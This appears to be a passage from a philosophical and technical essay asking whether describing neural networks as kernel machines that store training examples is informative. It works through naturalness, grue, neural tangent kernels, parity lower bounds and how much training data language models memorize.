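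Any property, however arbitrary, can define a product kernel f(x)f(x′). Suppose f is 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else. The kernel is then 1 when both inputs belong to the class and 0 otherwise, so it measures similarity by a single shared property. This is sensible if the class is dogs and useless if it is an arbitrary list, but the kernel is positive definite either way.

Lewis therefore distinguishes a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. Properties can be more or less natural. Lewis thinks several accounts of naturalness could work, including one that leaves "natural" undefined.

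Lewis also used the distinction against Putnam's model-theoretic argument, which is about what words refer to. If the sentences a community accepts are consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of things to words makes all of those sentences true. Many assignments do, and Putnam argued that nothing makes one of them the correct one. Lewis replied that an assignment is better if it gives words natural properties to refer to. He credited the idea to Gary Merrill. According to the University of Manchester's *letter of the month september 2018* (2018), Merrill had proposed it in 1980 as the move Putnam's opponents should make, without endorsing it himself.

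A defender of kernel descriptions can likewise say that many kernels reproduce a model but only a few are eligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* finds a possible measure of eligibility in Lewis's later work. On this measure, one property is more natural than another if it can be defined more simply in terms of perfectly natural properties. The entry calls it an open question whether this proposal succeeds.

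Simplicity alone doesn't exclude every contrived kernel. The Gaussian kernel takes one line to define, while the product kernel for a large network takes as long to define as the network. But if f(x) = x² + 1, the product kernel is (x² + 1)(x′² + 1), which is at least as simple as the Gaussian.

### Grue and the starting vocabulary

Nelson Goodman raised the deeper problem that simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts from. In Sider's version, from *Lewis on Naturalness*, an object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not first observed before then. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, so expecting later emeralds to be like earlier ones doesn't settle whether we should expect them to be green or grue.

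The puzzle can be restated with kernels. Let c be 1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one. Let s be 1 for a stone first observed before 3000 and −1 for any other. Then g = cs is 1 for grue stones and −1 for "bleen" ones, which are blue if first observed before 3000 and green otherwise. The kernel cc′ compares stones by colour, and the kernel gg′ compares them by whether they are grue. For the emeralds observed so far, c, s and g are all 1, so the kernels agree on all the data. A green stone first observed after 3000 has c = 1 and g = −1, so its similarity to the stored emeralds is 1 under the colour kernel and −1 under the grue kernel.

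An obvious objection to grue is that its definition mentions a date. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) sets out Goodman's reply that if one starts from "grue" and "bleen" instead, "green" is the word that needs a date. The definitions are symmetric, because g = cs implies c = gs.

Lewis would answer that green things resemble one another and grue things don't, whichever words we start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* also describes sceptics who think this view projects human interests onto the world. Norton (2006) argues in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new* that the symmetry Goodman relies on undermines his argument. When two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, people normally treat them as two ways of stating the same facts.

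In machine learning, this symmetry rarely holds. An engineer has given the program its inputs in one format, and the program computes only with that format. The defender can therefore rely on how people built the system, without first settling which properties are natural. But a different format would give a different kernel, so this reply supports only claims about the system as built.

### Three conditions for a natural kernel

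The defender's reply becomes testable if a natural kernel has to meet three conditions:

1. Someone could write the kernel down before seeing the labels. Otherwise, it may already contain the answers.
2. The architecture determines the kernel and leaves the interpreter nothing to choose. Otherwise, it may fit only because somebody adjusted it, as Putnam adjusted his grouping of the rock's states.
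3. One can state which inputs count as similar without mentioning the learned function. Otherwise, "the model gives similar answers to similar inputs" may mean only that it gives similar answers where it gives similar answers.

The product kernel f(x)f(x′), where f is the learned function, fails all three because f depends on the labels, not because of the kernel's form. If someone chooses a function h before seeing any labels, a kernel machine using h(x)h(x′) can learn only multiples of h. Saying that a network behaves like this machine is therefore a strong claim, and it will almost always be false.

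The Gaussian kernel meets the first condition unless its width is tuned on labelled data. It also meets the third, because it depends only on the distance between the inputs. It meets the second in a program built as a Gaussian kernel machine, where the design determines the kernel, but not in a typical neural network, where nothing in the architecture selects a Gaussian kernel and the interpreter chooses it.

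### The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network

Some neural networks have a kernel that meets all three conditions, at least in an idealized limit. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as the layers become infinitely wide. In a network of ordinary width, the tangent kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the limit, it converges to a fixed formula before training and stays constant during training. The formula depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function each neuron applies and the variance of the starting weights.

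The kernel can stay constant while the network learns because the output adds up the effects of many neurons. As the layers widen, the change in each neuron's activity shrinks to zero, but together these changes still alter the output.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no bias terms and inputs scaled to a standard length, the formula reduces to

K(x, x′) = [sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ] / 2π,

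where θ is the angle between the inputs. Two inputs score 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.471 if they are 60 degrees apart, 0.159 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. Anyone can calculate these numbers without training a network or seeing a label.

When the tangent kernel is constant during training, Domingos's coefficients no longer depend on the query. The trained network then equals its starting function plus a kernel machine in the strict sense, so the equivalence is not trivial in this case.

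Goodman's worry returns in a mild form. Jacot and colleagues scale the weights by the width of the layers and multiply the bias terms by a constant β. They note that this doesn't change the set of functions the network can represent, but it does change its derivatives, and hence the kernel. The same thing happens with a straight line f(x) = wx + βv, whose parameters w and v both start at zero. The tangent kernel is xx′ + β². After training on the single example (1, 1), the line predicts 2 at x = 3 if β = 1, but 2.98 if β = 0.1. The choice of parameters acts like a choice of vocabulary, but the engineer makes it when building the network, so it gives the interpreter no freedom.

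### The path kernel

The path kernel also leaves the interpreter nothing to choose, so it isn't contrived the way Putnam's mapping is. But it depends on the training run as well as the architecture, so nobody can write it down until the run it is supposed to explain has finished.

In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, the labels changed which inputs had similar gradients. They trained a two-layer network on a sine wave and on a square wave, which jumps between two values. Nearby inputs had similar gradients after training on the sine wave, but after training on the square wave, they could have very different gradients if they were near a jump. One could not have derived this difference from the architecture alone.

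The path kernel's definition also refers to the gradients of every function the model computed during training, so it doesn't give an account of similarity that is independent of the model. Researchers can sometimes find such an account by studying the kernel. For modular addition, a Recursive Feature Machine learned a kernel that favours pairs with the same sum, a kind of similarity we can describe without mentioning the machine.

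| Kernel | Available before the labels? | Determined by the architecture? | Similarity statable without the learned function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product kernel f(x)f(x′) | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | Yes, apart from tuning its width | Only in a machine built to use it | Yes |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | Yes | Yes, including the choice of parameters | Yes |
| Path kernel | No | Only together with the data and the training run | Only if someone discovers how |

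*Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* makes one claim about the last two kernels. It describes a scale from networks whose internal features barely change to those whose features change greatly, and concludes that all of them behave as kernel machines with either a fixed or an evolving kernel. With a fixed kernel, someone can predict what a network will learn, but with an evolving one they can only reconstruct what it did learn.

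A model isn't necessarily a memory just because its kernel meets all three conditions. The tangent kernels of both small models compared earlier meet them, but one model is a lookup table and the other learns to double its input.

### What a fixed kernel excludes

The defender still has to explain why a fixed kernel is informative when it is universal. If sums of Gaussian kernels can approximate any continuous function, it is unclear what describing a function as a Gaussian kernel machine rules out.

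A kernel machine can fail to learn a function from a limited number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure this with a quantity called learnability. They fit a kernel machine to n training inputs labeled with a target function f, which is scaled so that its average squared value is 1. The learnability of f is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over all inputs, where f̂ is the function the machine learns. It is 1 if f̂ matches f exactly and 0 if f̂ is zero everywhere.

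Suppose there are only two possible inputs, A and B, which are equally likely. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. Every function on these inputs is a weighted sum of two orthogonal functions. The "same" function is 1 at both inputs, and the "different" function is 1 at A and −1 at B.

When the kernel machine is trained on A alone, it makes the same predictions for both functions, 1 at A and 0.5 at B, because both give A the label 1. The learnability of the "same" function is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and that of the "different" function is (1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5)/2 = 0.25. These add up to 1, the number of training examples. A different similarity between A and B would divide this total differently.

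| Similarity of A and B | Learnability of "same" | Learnability of "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 (lookup table) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Simon and colleagues prove that, for any complete set of orthogonal functions, the learnabilities add up to exactly n if the machine fits its examples without a penalty, and to less than n with one. They call this a conservation law. Changing the kernel can move learnability from one function to another but can't raise the total above n.

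All four kernels in the table can express every function on A and B, and with both examples they learn any function perfectly. With one example, each must favour some functions over others. If the similarity is 0.9 and the true function is "different", the machine predicts 0.9 at B, where the correct value is −1. Its mean squared error is 1.805, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, where the error is 1.

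The restriction is severe in larger problems. With a million equally likely inputs and a thousand examples, a complete set contains a million functions, with an average learnability of 0.001. Simon and colleagues also show that the expected error on a function is at least (1 − L)², where L is its learnability, so most functions in the set have errors close to 1. The same limit explains why some simple rules, such as parity, need very many examples.

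So a claim that a network behaves like a kernel machine with a particular fixed kernel could be shown false, because it implies which functions the network will learn and how quickly. Simon and colleagues tested such predictions on networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, using artificial data and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions closely matched the networks' results, and in one experiment they remained good down to a width of 20.

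The product kernel carries no such risk. With one stored example, f has learnability 1 and every function orthogonal to f has learnability 0, so f accounts for the whole total. Building the kernel requires already knowing f.

### A fixed kernel that generalizes first and memorizes later

Fixed kernels can also make surprising predictions. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used them to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input. Each task in their experiment is a hidden list of coefficients. The model sees several inputs with noisy outputs calculated from these coefficients and has to predict the output for one more input.

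All the training data come from a small number of tasks, 16 in one experiment. A model could therefore do well by identifying which task probably produced the examples and using that task's coefficients. It could also do well by estimating the coefficients directly from the examples, which would work for new tasks too.

Turnbull and Simon analysed a class of kernels that depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. A machine with such a kernel learns simple components of its target first and more complicated ones as the data increase. With little data, it learns the average of the training tasks. With more, it comes close to the method that works on new tasks. With still more, its predictions move towards the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rises again. This is the reverse of grokking, in which the network memorizes first. The theory agreed with experiments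 on up to 50,000 training samples, and they used it to predict results for up to a trillion.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model can learn in context without changing its features. The theory also implies that memorization in transformers, whose features do change, depends on fine statistical details of the set of training tasks. When they removed those details but kept the number of tasks the same, transformers began to memorize much later.

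This strongly supports the claim that a natural kernel makes a description informative. But it doesn't support the inference that a kernel machine is a memorizer, because a machine that always sums the same kernel over stored examples generalizes at one amount of data and memorizes its tasks at another.

### How far kernels change in training

The infinite-width kernel describes a real network only to the extent that the network's own kernel stays constant during training. Researchers call training lazy when the kernel barely changes and rich when it changes substantially.

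Many doubt that lazy training explains much of deep learning. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." In comments on the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, its author cites a comparison of trained networks with kernel machines that used the networks' tangent kernels. The kernel machines were less accurate by 0.5 percent on MNIST, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gap grew with task difficulty, as one would expect if harder tasks require features that the starting kernel lacks.

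When a kernel changes, much of the change can happen early. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points over 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 passes and was almost constant after about 200. A kernel measured late in training may therefore look fixed even though the labels helped form it.

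Studies seem to disagree on whether kernels come to match the labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that the match between labels and the tangent kernel of the last layer rises as a network groks. But *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that the match barely changes on standard image data. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds that it is preserved through training on CIFAR-10, even though the kernel may change.

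The tasks may explain the difference. *Label-NTK Alignments* argues that similar inputs usually have similar labels, so a kernel that gives high scores to similar inputs fits the labels from the start. In the two-input example, this means the true function is usually "same", not "different". Photographs often meet this assumption, but modular addition doesn't, because changing one number by 1 changes the answer. On such a task, the kernel has to change before it can fit the labels.

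### Fine-tuned language models

For language models, the best evidence of nearly constant kernels comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compared kernels of LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, before and after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It measured their alignment, which is 1 when two tables of kernel values are proportional. Alignment was above 0.95 at every depth and text position tested, with a median of 0.980.

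That figure makes the kernel seem more constant than it is. By the usual formula, the two-input kernels with similarities 0.9 and 0.5 have an alignment of 0.964, but going from the first to the second raises the learnability of the "different" function from 0.05 to 0.25. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports that the kernel changes early in training, by an amount that depends on the task, and uses the fixed-kernel analysis as a guide to design rather than an exact description.

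Other results also don't show that the kernel stays constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that the tangent kernel of a language model changes in size during fine-tuning while its main directions stay stable. If so, fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already has. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning doesn't always behave as if the kernel were fixed, and proposes penalizing weights for moving away from their original values. This penalty produces lazy training but also changes the procedure the theory was supposed to explain.

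### Recursive feature machines

Recursive feature machines make it easier to see what a changing kernel contributes, because they are kernel machines in the strict sense at every round. Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole (2022) introduced them in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, after proposing that neural networks learn features by giving more weight to the directions of the input that most affect their output.

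The method measures this with the average gradient outer product. One calculates the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, multiplies it by its transpose to form a matrix, and averages the matrices. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the first fit is f(x) = 2x₁. The gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so the average matrix has 4 in its top left corner and 0 elsewhere. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) explains that the next kernel usually uses the square root of this matrix, which here has 2 in that corner. The squared distance between x and x′ then becomes 2(x₁ − x₁′)². Two inputs that differ only in their second coordinate now have a Gaussian similarity of 1, however large that difference is.

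*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that a learned kernel of this type is the same as an ordinary kernel applied to transformed inputs. We can therefore say either that the machine learned a new measure of similarity or that it learned features and compared them using the original measure. *xRFM* (2025), which applies the method to tables of data, uses the second description and likens the feature learning to principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most) guided by the labels.

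A single round can be enough to find the relevant directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) considers targets that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The first fit mainly captures the simple part of the target, but its gradients reveal all the relevant directions. The first update then stretches the kernel along those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

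### Whether the kernel or the examples explain the output

A defender of the memory view could accept that real kernels change and rely on the learned kernel instead. Critics can reply that the learned kernel, rather than the stored examples, then explains the model's success. In the modular addition experiment, the machine stored the same pairs in every round and began to answer new pairs correctly only after its kernel changed.

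The kernel also came from the examples, as the defender can point out, but it doesn't follow that the kernel is a record of them. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) study the linear version of the method on random inputs with noisy labels. They prove that in every round the learned matrix stays close to the one that infinite data would produce. The error is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the problem and n the number of examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Two large samples from the same source would therefore give nearly the same kernel, even if they had no examples in common.

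Researchers also use learned kernels without looking at the examples. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits recursive feature machines to the internal activations of AI models and takes the main directions of the resulting matrix as vectors that represent concepts.

Still, the rejoinder goes too far if it leaves the examples no role. A perfect kernel for addition modulo 61 gives two pairs of numbers a similarity of 1 if they have the same sum modulo 61 and 0 otherwise. This kernel sorts the 3,721 possible pairs into 61 groups of 61, but it doesn't determine which answer belongs to which group. The machine needs one stored example from each group to supply the answer, and any pair in the group will do. A lookup table for the same task needs all 3,721 pairs. Between these extremes, the more of the task the kernel captures, the less it matters which examples the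 machine stores.

If the tangent kernel stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, someone could calculate it before seeing the fine-tuning labels, and the change in the model's output is approximately a kernel machine over the fine-tuning examples. A defender can therefore make an informative claim about those examples. But the kernel comes from the pretrained model, whose output also enters the formula as a starting function that varies with the query. The sum has no terms for the pretraining text, which is what people usually have in mind when they call language models memorizers.

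## The reply from efficiency: a description should not cost more than what it describes

Defenders of the kernel description can also appeal to efficiency, which doesn't require them to say which kernels are natural. On this reply, redescribing a system is informative if the new description takes about as much storage and computation as the system, or less. It is trivial if translating between the two takes as much work as the task itself. The triviality objection shows only that a suitable sum over examples exists for almost any function, not how many examples the sum needs, how large its coefficients are or how long it takes to evaluate.

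### A waterfall that plays chess

In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used computational complexity to answer a version of Putnam's argument that uses a waterfall. Suppose the water can start in any of n states, each of which leads to a different final state. For any rule σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n, we can label the i-th starting state i and the final state it leads to σ(i). Under these labels the waterfall computes σ, which could encode a way of choosing chess moves.

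Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to play chess. They would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and another to turn its final state into a good move. But whoever labels the final states must already know the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well with about the same time and memory without consulting it.

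Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, faces a similar difficulty. Complexity theorists compare two problems by asking whether a solver for one would help solve the other. If the procedure that uses the solver is powerful enough to solve the second problem alone, it doesn't need the solver, and the comparison is uninformative. Theorists therefore limit the procedure, for example to a very small working memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall means something only if the translation between them is too weak to carry out either one by itself.

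We can test a kernel in the same way, by removing the stored examples and checking whether someone who can evaluate the kernel could still find the learned function's output with about as much computation as before. They could with the product kernel f(x)f(x′), because evaluating it starts with computing f(x). The formula for a Gaussian kernel contains no information about the labels, so they could not find the output from it without the examples.

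A limit on total computation would also fail to exclude the product kernel, which takes only about two evaluations of f where the original system takes one. To exclude it, the defender has to require that the stored examples save some of the computation.

### Compression and real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more general account, on which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. Its examples are pictures of ten rows of ninety dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Someone who knows the rule only has to list the exceptions, which takes about 73 bits in an efficient code if 1 percent of the dots are the wrong colour, and about 730 bits if 25 percent are. At 50 percent the list takes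 all 900 bits, so knowing the rule saves nothing.

In a footnote, he considers the shortcut of naming the pictures A to F and transmitting a single letter. But a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would be 900 bits long. Similarly, the product kernel's formula, f(x)f(x′), looks short only because the letter f names the whole network.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Someone could in principle build a chess computer in this grid out of trillions of cells. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following those cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while an observer who knew that it played chess could guess the move by looking for a good one. Describing the grid as a chess player therefore saves an enormous amount of work, but describing Aaronson's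 waterfall that way saves none.

### The size of a conversational lookup table

Lookup tables raise the question of efficiency most directly. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Block argues that this machine could converse as well as a person but would have the intelligence of a toaster.

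He also estimates its size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Storing the conversations as a tree, with each shared opening stored only once, removes much duplication, but the number of branches still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

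A language model that fits on a disk and holds an hour's conversation therefore cannot be a table of this kind, which counts against one version of the memory view. But people who call language models memorizers usually mean that they have a limited store of text and a way of matching new questions to it, and Block's number doesn't apply to that.

Another of Block's examples shows why the count has to include everything that contributes to an answer. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. He plays brilliantly with almost no effort because the grandmasters are doing the thinking. Counting only the stored examples of a product kernel machine is the same mistake as counting only Jones's effort.

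### Four costs

A sum over examples has at least four costs:

1. **Number of stored examples.** This is the number of terms with nonzero coefficients.
2. **Size of the coefficients.** The norm ‖f‖ measures this, provided the kernels are scaled so that no input has a similarity above 1 with itself. A large norm usually means that large terms almost cancel, so that small errors in the kernel values can ruin the output.
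3. **Time to evaluate the kernel.** This is the work needed to compare one query with one stored example.
4. **Length of description.** This is the number of bits needed to write down the kernel, examples and coefficients. For a thousand numbers labeled with their doubles, a table has to list a thousand labels, while the rule "multiply by 2" fits in a few words.

A description can require few resources by one of these measures and very many by another. Parity is a good example because it is easy to compute.

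### Parity with Gaussian kernels

The parity function takes a string of d bits and returns 1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. A program can compute it by starting at 1 and changing sign each time it reads a 1. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) prove that a sum of equal-width Gaussians centred on d-bit inputs, with or without an offset, needs at least 2^(d−1) terms to give the right sign on every input.

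For d = 3 there are eight inputs, and the theorem requires at least four Gaussians. Four are enough if they are centered on the inputs with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110) and their width is such that changing one bit halves the kernel value. At 000, the four kernel values are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. At 001, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125, which add up to 1.625. By symmetry, every even input gives 1.75 and every odd input gives 1.625. A coefficient of 16 on each Gaussian and an offset of −27 turn these totals into exactly 1 and −1.

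For d = 30, the minimum is 2²⁹, or 536,870,912 Gaussians. With the same width, the totals for even and odd inputs are each about 96,000 and differ by less than a billionth, so producing 1 and −1 takes coefficients of about 2.1 billion and an offset of about −206 trillion. In the Gaussian's function space, the smallest norm of a function that matches parity on all the inputs is about 1.07 billion, compared with 75 for a function that equals 1 on all of them.

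Bengio and colleagues first show, by induction on the number of bits, that in a sum without an offset, each of the 2^d inputs must have a nonzero coefficient with the same sign as its label. If a sum with an offset had fewer than 2^(d−1) nonzero coefficients, more than half the inputs would have a coefficient of zero, including at least one even and one odd input. On the d-bit inputs, an offset is equivalent to adding the same amount to every coefficient. That would give these two inputs coefficients of the same sign, but the first result requires opposite signs.

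A lookup table could compute parity with the same number of entries, by listing every even input and treating all others as odd. So redescribing the sign-changing program as a Gaussian kernel machine would produce a description as large as a lookup table and make the program look like one.

The bound depends on where the centres are. Bengio and colleagues note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if the centres can go anywhere. For example, each centre can be at a point (t, t, …, t). Its squared distance from an input with s ones is s(1 − t)² + (d − s)t², which depends only on s. Each Gaussian is then a constant times rˢ, where r depends on t, and d + 1 such functions with different values of r can match any values at s = 0, 1, …, d. For 30 bits, 31 Gaussians replace 537 million. But a point such as (0.3, 0.3, …, 0.3) is not a string of bits and could never be a training example, so the smaller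 sum doesn't help someone who wants to describe the program as a memory.

| Parity of 30 bits | Gaussians centred on inputs | Product kernel | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | 536,870,912 | 1 | 0 |
| Size of each coefficient | About 2.1 billion | 1 | None |
| Work for one kernel value | Comparing 30 bits | Computing parity twice | None |
| Length of description | Short, because a rule generates the centres | Short | Short |

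The Gaussian sum would pass a test based on description length alone, because "one Gaussian on every even input" is a short phrase. The product kernel would pass if we counted only stored examples. A defender who relies on efficiency therefore has to check all four measures, and also whether the kernel already contains the answer.

The same paper includes a result for functions of one variable, credited to earlier work by Michael Schmitt. A sum of k Gaussians, with or without an offset, crosses zero at most 2k times. Steinwart's 110 alternating stripes require 109 changes of sign, so they need at least 55 Gaussians. The Gaussian kernel can fit the stripes, but the number of Gaussians needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of stripes.

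### Lower bounds for every kernel

The parity theorem covers only Gaussian kernels, and another kernel might do better. For any single known function, the product kernel does better because it needs only one example. A bound that covers every kernel must therefore apply to a whole class of functions, with the kernel chosen before the target is known.

In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) trace the study of such limits to work that includes a 2002 paper by Shai Ben-David, Nadav Eiron and Hans Ulrich Simon. That work led to two measures. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can produce every function in the class. The margin complexity is how long the weight vectors must be when the number of features is unlimited but each input's feature vector is limited to length 1. These measures roughly correspond to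 the first two costs. They are also connected, because a class on a finite set of inputs that needs only short weight vectors also needs fairly few features.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof of a bound of this kind. Take N functions that are orthogonal to one another, each with an average squared value of 1. With the kernel fixed, sums over n examples span at most n dimensions, so the best approximations capture shares of the functions' squared sizes that add up to at most n. The average share is therefore at most n/N, and the average squared error is at least 1 − n/N. To guarantee an error of at most ε on every function, the machine needs

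n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

Each subset of the d bits defines one parity function, so there are 2^d of these functions, all orthogonal. With 30 bits and an allowed error of 0.1, any kernel method needs at least 966 million examples. If the functions are restricted to subsets of exactly three of the 30 bits, there are 4,060 of them and the minimum is 3,654 examples.

These limits hold even if the learner chooses its inputs, provided it does so before seeing any labels. Other methods benefit much more from choosing inputs. Without noise, 30 inputs, each with a single 1 in a different position, are enough to identify any parity function on 30 bits, because each label shows whether the bit set to 1 belongs to the subset. Hsu notes that efficient algorithms exist even when some labels are wrong.

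*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows a related limit. If the number of nearly orthogonal functions grows faster than any polynomial in the input size, no kernel class of polynomial size can approximate all of them even weakly. Simon and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn one target, the parity of all the bits. Their bound applies to every kernel whose value doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together, including the tangent kernel of a fully connected network. With 30 bits and an error of 0.01, such a kernel needs at least 483 million examples.

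A universal kernel can therefore approximate every continuous function, but not all of them efficiently. Critics should be careful with such bounds, because representing a function exactly can take far more features than approximating it well. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of functions on n bits for which the number of features needed for exact representation grows faster than any polynomial in n. If the features can be random and a small error rate ε is acceptable, a number proportional to n⁴/ε is enough. Their method for proving lower bounds also works for squared error. It does not yet work for a classifier's error rate, where a similarly strong bound would settle a long-standing problem about circuits.

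None of these bounds applies to the path kernel, which depends on the labels. Domingos counts this as a strength. He cites the 2005 result on Gaussians and argues that path kernels can represent highly variable functions better, because they compare the model's derivatives at two inputs instead of measuring the distance between the inputs. A network that learns parity from a few thousand examples would have a path-kernel sum with only a few thousand terms. Most of the computation would then go into evaluating the kernel.

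### What the path-kernel form costs

A model with one billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes. The path kernel depends on the parameters at every step of training, so if the model is trained for 100,000 steps, a direct implementation of Domingos's formula would save 100,000 copies, or 200 terabytes.

It would also need the training data. If each step used 200,000 tokens, the whole run would use 20 billion, or 40 gigabytes at two bytes per token.

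The time needed to answer a query grows even more. The network runs once to score a possible next word, but the formula needs the gradient of that score at each of the 100,000 saved settings. Calculating a gradient takes about three times as long as running the network, so the formula takes as long as about 300,000 runs. This estimate treats each training step as a single point on the path, whereas an accurate match in the MNIST experiment by Bell and colleagues took 200 evaluations within each step.

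The formula also compares the query's gradients with those of the training examples. If every predicted token counts as an example, there are 20 billion gradients with a billion entries each. Storing them at two bytes per entry would take 40 exabytes, or 20 billion times as much space as the model. Recalculating them would mean repeating the training run.

One could save space by keeping only the data, the training program and the random starting point, and retraining the model for every query. This description comes to little more than 40 gigabytes. It is 5,000 times shorter than the saved parameters but still 20 times the size of the model, and each answer takes as long as training did.

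Some networks can be stored in fewer numbers as kernel machines than as network parameters. Suppose a network with 100 million parameters is wide enough for its tangent kernel to stay almost constant, starts with an output of zero, and learns from 1,000 images of 784 pixels. A kernel machine with the infinite-width formula would store about 785,000 numbers and make nearly the same predictions. By the efficiency reply's standard, describing this network as a kernel machine is informative.

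### The description that superposition makes cheap

Domingos anticipates the objection about efficiency. Ordinary kernel methods compare every pair of training examples during learning, so a million examples require a table of a trillion similarities. They also store examples separately and match them one at a time. Domingos replies that holding the examples in superposition avoids both problems. He describes the remaining problem as a trade-off between capturing the target function accurately and limiting the memory and computation needed to store and match the superposition.

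However, the resources he counts are those needed to run the network. A query passes through 2 gigabytes of parameters once, and no step refers to a training example. The sum over examples takes little computation only after someone has added up its terms, which leaves no separate terms. The same is true of the cubic kernel machine whose thousand examples reduce to four numbers.

So the defender can choose between two descriptions. The sum with a term for each example supports talk of memory, but it takes at least 100,000 times as much storage as the model if the parameters are saved at every step. The parameters take far less storage, but describing them is the same as describing the network. Domingos's answer shows only the undisputed point that the network is efficient.

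A defender could object that a compressed archive still contains its files, even though nobody can point to where a particular sentence is stored. This comparison is fair, and since we can recover the files from an archive, it suggests testing how much of the training data we could recover from the parameters.

### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization using compression. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode with the model's help. They compare this length with the length under a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of data. They count the bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference model as "unintended memorization", meaning information about that particular text.

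They don't accept a model's ability to output a text as proof that it memorized the text. A model that completes a sum correctly may be able to add. The right prompt can also make a language model produce almost any string, but then most of the information may come from the prompt, much as the information in Aaronson's example comes from whoever labels the waterfall.

To measure how much transformers can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained them on random token sequences, which contain no rule to learn, so any compression must come from memorization. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83, so doubling the precision added little.

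The billion-parameter model cannot store all of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Spread evenly over 20 billion training tokens, this is 0.18 bits per token, or one yes-or-no answer for every five or six tokens. The model could instead use all its capacity on some of the tokens. If a token took 4 bits to encode on average, it could store 900 million tokens in full, or 4.5 percent of its training data, and nothing about the rest.

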